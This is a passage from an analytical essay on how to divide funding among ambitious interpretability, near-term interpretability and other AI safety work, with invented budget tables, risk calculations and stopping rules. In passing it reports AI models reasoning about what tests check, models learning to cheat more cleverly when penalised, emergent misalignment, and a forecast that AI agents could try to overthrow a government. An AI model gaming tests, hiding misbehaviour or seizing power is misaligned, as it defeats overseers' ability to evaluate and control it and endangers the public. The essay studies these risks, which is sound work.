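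Newton and Darwin are also poor evidence about how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because people remember them for succeeding. A fair estimate would have to include everyone who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. Ngo's objection is still a good reason not to demand a practical use from every project. Funders can ask for evidence that a finding is true without asking how it will be used. A researcher who correctly predicts from a circuit how a model will respond to new inputs has passed a demanding test, even if nobody has a use for the circuit yet.

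### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Some critics would move resources away from the study of neurons and circuits altogether. Dan Hendrycks, a long-time sceptic, left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety. When DeepMind announced its change of direction, he said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He favours representation engineering, which overlaps in practice with the steering that DeepMind and Anthropic now use. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether anyone should keep trying to understand models at the level of neurons and circuits.

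Behavioural testing is another candidate. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches that OpenAI uses: running fixed sets of tests for known problems, watching how models behave in training and in real use, and having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. These approaches directly measure what a model does, which is ultimately what matters, but nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Tests also go out of date, because a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

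OpenAI compared how models behave in tests and in production. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is checking, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so a company could use the tests to decide which of two models was safer. It couldn't rely on them to estimate how often either model would misbehave, and a decision about whether to release a model at all may depend on that rate. White-box work is most likely to be worth the effort for release decisions of this kind.

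Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research spends most of his time on cheap measures that AI companies could adopt even with small safety budgets, and on how to get companies to increase those budgets slightly. These measures can limit the damage from a model that nobody understands or trusts. They compete with interpretability for some of the same people, and companies can adopt them before researchers agree on what a feature is.

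### How much time is left?

A short deadline favours work that is useful soon, but forecasts of AI progress differ widely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, predicts much faster progress within a year or two, as AI systems automate AI research. He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. The research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The group's survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060, so these forecasts can change a lot in a year, and the 2023 survey is now old.

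A funder can turn such dates into a yearly risk that the important decisions will come before the research does. Even odds within two years imply a risk of about 29% a year, and even odds by 2047 imply about 3%. Christiano didn't give the first figure, which is one way to put a number on a forecast like his.

"Ten years of work" can also refer to either calendar time or labour. Some results need calendar time, for instance because researchers have to wait for a new generation of models to test whether a mechanism predicts how those models behave. Others need a great deal of labour, such as tracing and checking millions of connections, and AI systems could do much of that faster. One supporter of ambitious research said that a project should count as "promising" if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

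The next table uses invented values. Full understanding is worth 4 units if it arrives in time, and near-term work is worth 2. Near-term work takes one year. Full understanding takes ten years with human labour alone, or four if people work for the first two years and AI agents then do the remaining eight years' work in two.

| Yearly risk that decisions come first | Full understanding, human labour | Full understanding, with AI labour | Near-term work |
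|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 15% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With or without AI labour, full understanding is the better choice at a risk of 5%, and near-term work is better at 30%. At 15%, the answer depends on AI labour. But AI labour would probably also speed up AI development and so raise the risk. If it raised the risk from 15% to 30%, full understanding would be worth 1.0 instead of 0.8, but near-term work would still be worth more, at 1.4.

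Some evidence suggests that the labour is becoming available. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they concern building models. Interpretability may speed up less, because someone still has to find out which of the agents' explanations are wrong.

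The prospect of cheap AI labour should affect what ambitious researchers do now. If tracing a model's circuits would cost $1 million in salaries today and $50,000 in agent time two years from now, it makes sense to delay the tracing and start developing what the agents will need, such as tests that expose a wrong explanation and small models whose workings people already know. Gao's programme could supply both.

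A short forecast doesn't necessarily favour near-term work, either. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. If he is right that no current fix is dependable, slightly improving one may be worth less than a small chance of replacing them.

The time available also depends on what AI companies decide. In 2025, Amodei wrote of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In late 2026 his company, Anthropic, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security. If every developer did the same, and the yearly risk were 29%, each research project would be about 4% more likely to finish in time. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This is a large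 shift compared with the size of the interpretability field, which has perhaps a few hundred people, and it may matter more than the six-week delay.

### When the proxy becomes the goal

All sides in this debate measure progress with a proxy for what they want, and people can lose sight of the goal while improving the proxy. The reconstruction error of SAEs, for example, improved for a year, but DeepMind's team did not learn from it what they wanted to know. Practical tasks can fail in the same way. One task DeepMind suggests is to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow bad habit begins to misbehave much more widely. A method might suppress the answers that the test checks for and leave the broader tendency in place.

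How much a success means depends on how easily a useless method could achieve it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new method would help with real deception, and that a helpful method would pass the proxy task 80% of the time. A pass raises her estimate to only 33% if useless methods pass 40% of the time, but to 80% if they pass 5% of the time. Trying simple baselines first is a good way to check how easy the task is. If a keyword search can pass it, a pass won't reveal much about a more sophisticated method.

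Luck becomes a bigger problem as more teams work on the same task. If 20 equally good methods take a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will typically be about 9 points above the mean. Researchers who publish only that score will report progress where there was none. They can guard against this by setting aside a second task that nobody sees until the methods are final.

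A proxy can also become less reliable when developers train against it. Christiano warns that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. Real incidents are harder to game because nobody designed them as tests. But they are rare, and working out what happened in one may take months, so researchers can't use them for everyday feedback.

### From positions to a budget

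Few participants in this debate want to spend everything on one kind of work. DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and Gao accepts that less ambitious approaches may bring more immediate value. A funder therefore has to choose shares. If the value of each kind of work follows the logarithmic rule, one more unit of money adds *k/x*, where *x* is what that kind of work already receives. The best division makes this return equal everywhere, so each share is

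*share = k / (k₁ + k₂ + k₃)*

where each *k* is the scale of benefits from one kind of work, reduced to allow for results that arrive too late. The table shows how three views might look as budgets. The percentages are invented, and none of the people in it proposed them.

| View | Full understanding | Near-term uses | Elsewhere | What the split depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 50% | 25% | 25% | Stricter tests keep leading to better explanations, and there is time to use them |
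| DeepMind and Anthropic | 15% | 50% | 35% | Partial understanding solves problems that cheaper methods can't |
| Hendrycks | 5% | 35%, mostly on representations | 60% | Networks are too complex to explain through their parts |

Under this rule, the shares change gradually as the forecast changes. In the earlier example with a 15% yearly risk, a funder splitting a budget between full understanding and near-term work would give full understanding 32% of the budget without AI labour and 55% with it.

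These are shares for all funders combined, and a single funder usually shouldn't copy them. Suppose a foundation agrees with the second row, but the field spends 40% on full understanding, 50% on near-term uses and 10% elsewhere. The foundation's next dollar would do more than nine times as much good elsewhere as on full understanding. If other funders had instead neglected full understanding, the same foundation might put its whole budget there.

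Two leading teams have moved away from the ambitious goal, which gives funders one reason to value the next ambitious grant more and another to value it less. If the rule applies to yearly effort and half the researchers leave, the return on one more researcher doubles. But the teams know the work well, so their departure is also evidence that the goal is less promising. A funder who lowered *k* by a third in response would still expect the next researcher to add a third more than before, while one who lowered it by two thirds would expect a third less.

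The share of funding for full understanding should rise if the labour needed to explain each further part of a model keeps falling, or if researchers use a mechanism from one model to predict how a later one will behave. It should also rise if independent tests confirm Cammarata's claims about readable neurons, which thezvi found had divided readers. Near-term work deserves more if white-box evidence changes real decisions that a black-box team with the same budget would have got wrong. Money should go elsewhere if models' written reasoning stays informative and behavioural tests continue to predict what models do in production.

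### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent years on a project can nearly always find a reason to continue, so it helps to agree on the conditions for stopping before the work begins. A usable stopping rule specifies a date, a measurement, a threshold and what will happen if the project misses the threshold. PIRAMID, a group that does fundamental research, including on learning theory, has published some of these elements. Its *piramid progress and plans* gives each team's targets for the next 6 to 12 months and says the group expects to revise some of its bets. But a promise to reassess is weaker than a stopping rule, because the people reassessing can decide afterwards what counts as failure.

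For an ambitious programme, a funder might choose random parts of a small model every year and have outsiders check the programme's explanations of them on new inputs. It could stop expanding the programme if the hours needed per correct explanation had not fallen after three years. It could end a near-term project after 12 months unless the project beats a well-tuned simple method on a task that the team hasn't seen. A company might stop relying on a set of behavioural tests once their ranking of models no longer matches how the models rank in real use.

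Strict stopping rules will end some good projects. If a single failed review ends a programme, a sound, ambitious one with a 70% chance of passing each yearly review has only a 34% chance of surviving three. Stopping only after two failures in a row raises that chance to 85%. But it also raises the chance that a hopeless programme, with a 20% chance of passing each review, survives all three, from less than 1% to 23%. The lenient rule suits cheap programmes with a very large possible payoff, and the strict rule suits expensive programmes funded on the promise of quick results.

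An ambitious programme that misses its targets could also shrink instead of closing entirely, keeping a few people to maintain its tests and small models. This would cost a small fraction of the original budget, and if AI labour later made the work ten times cheaper, those people would know what to ask AI agents to do.
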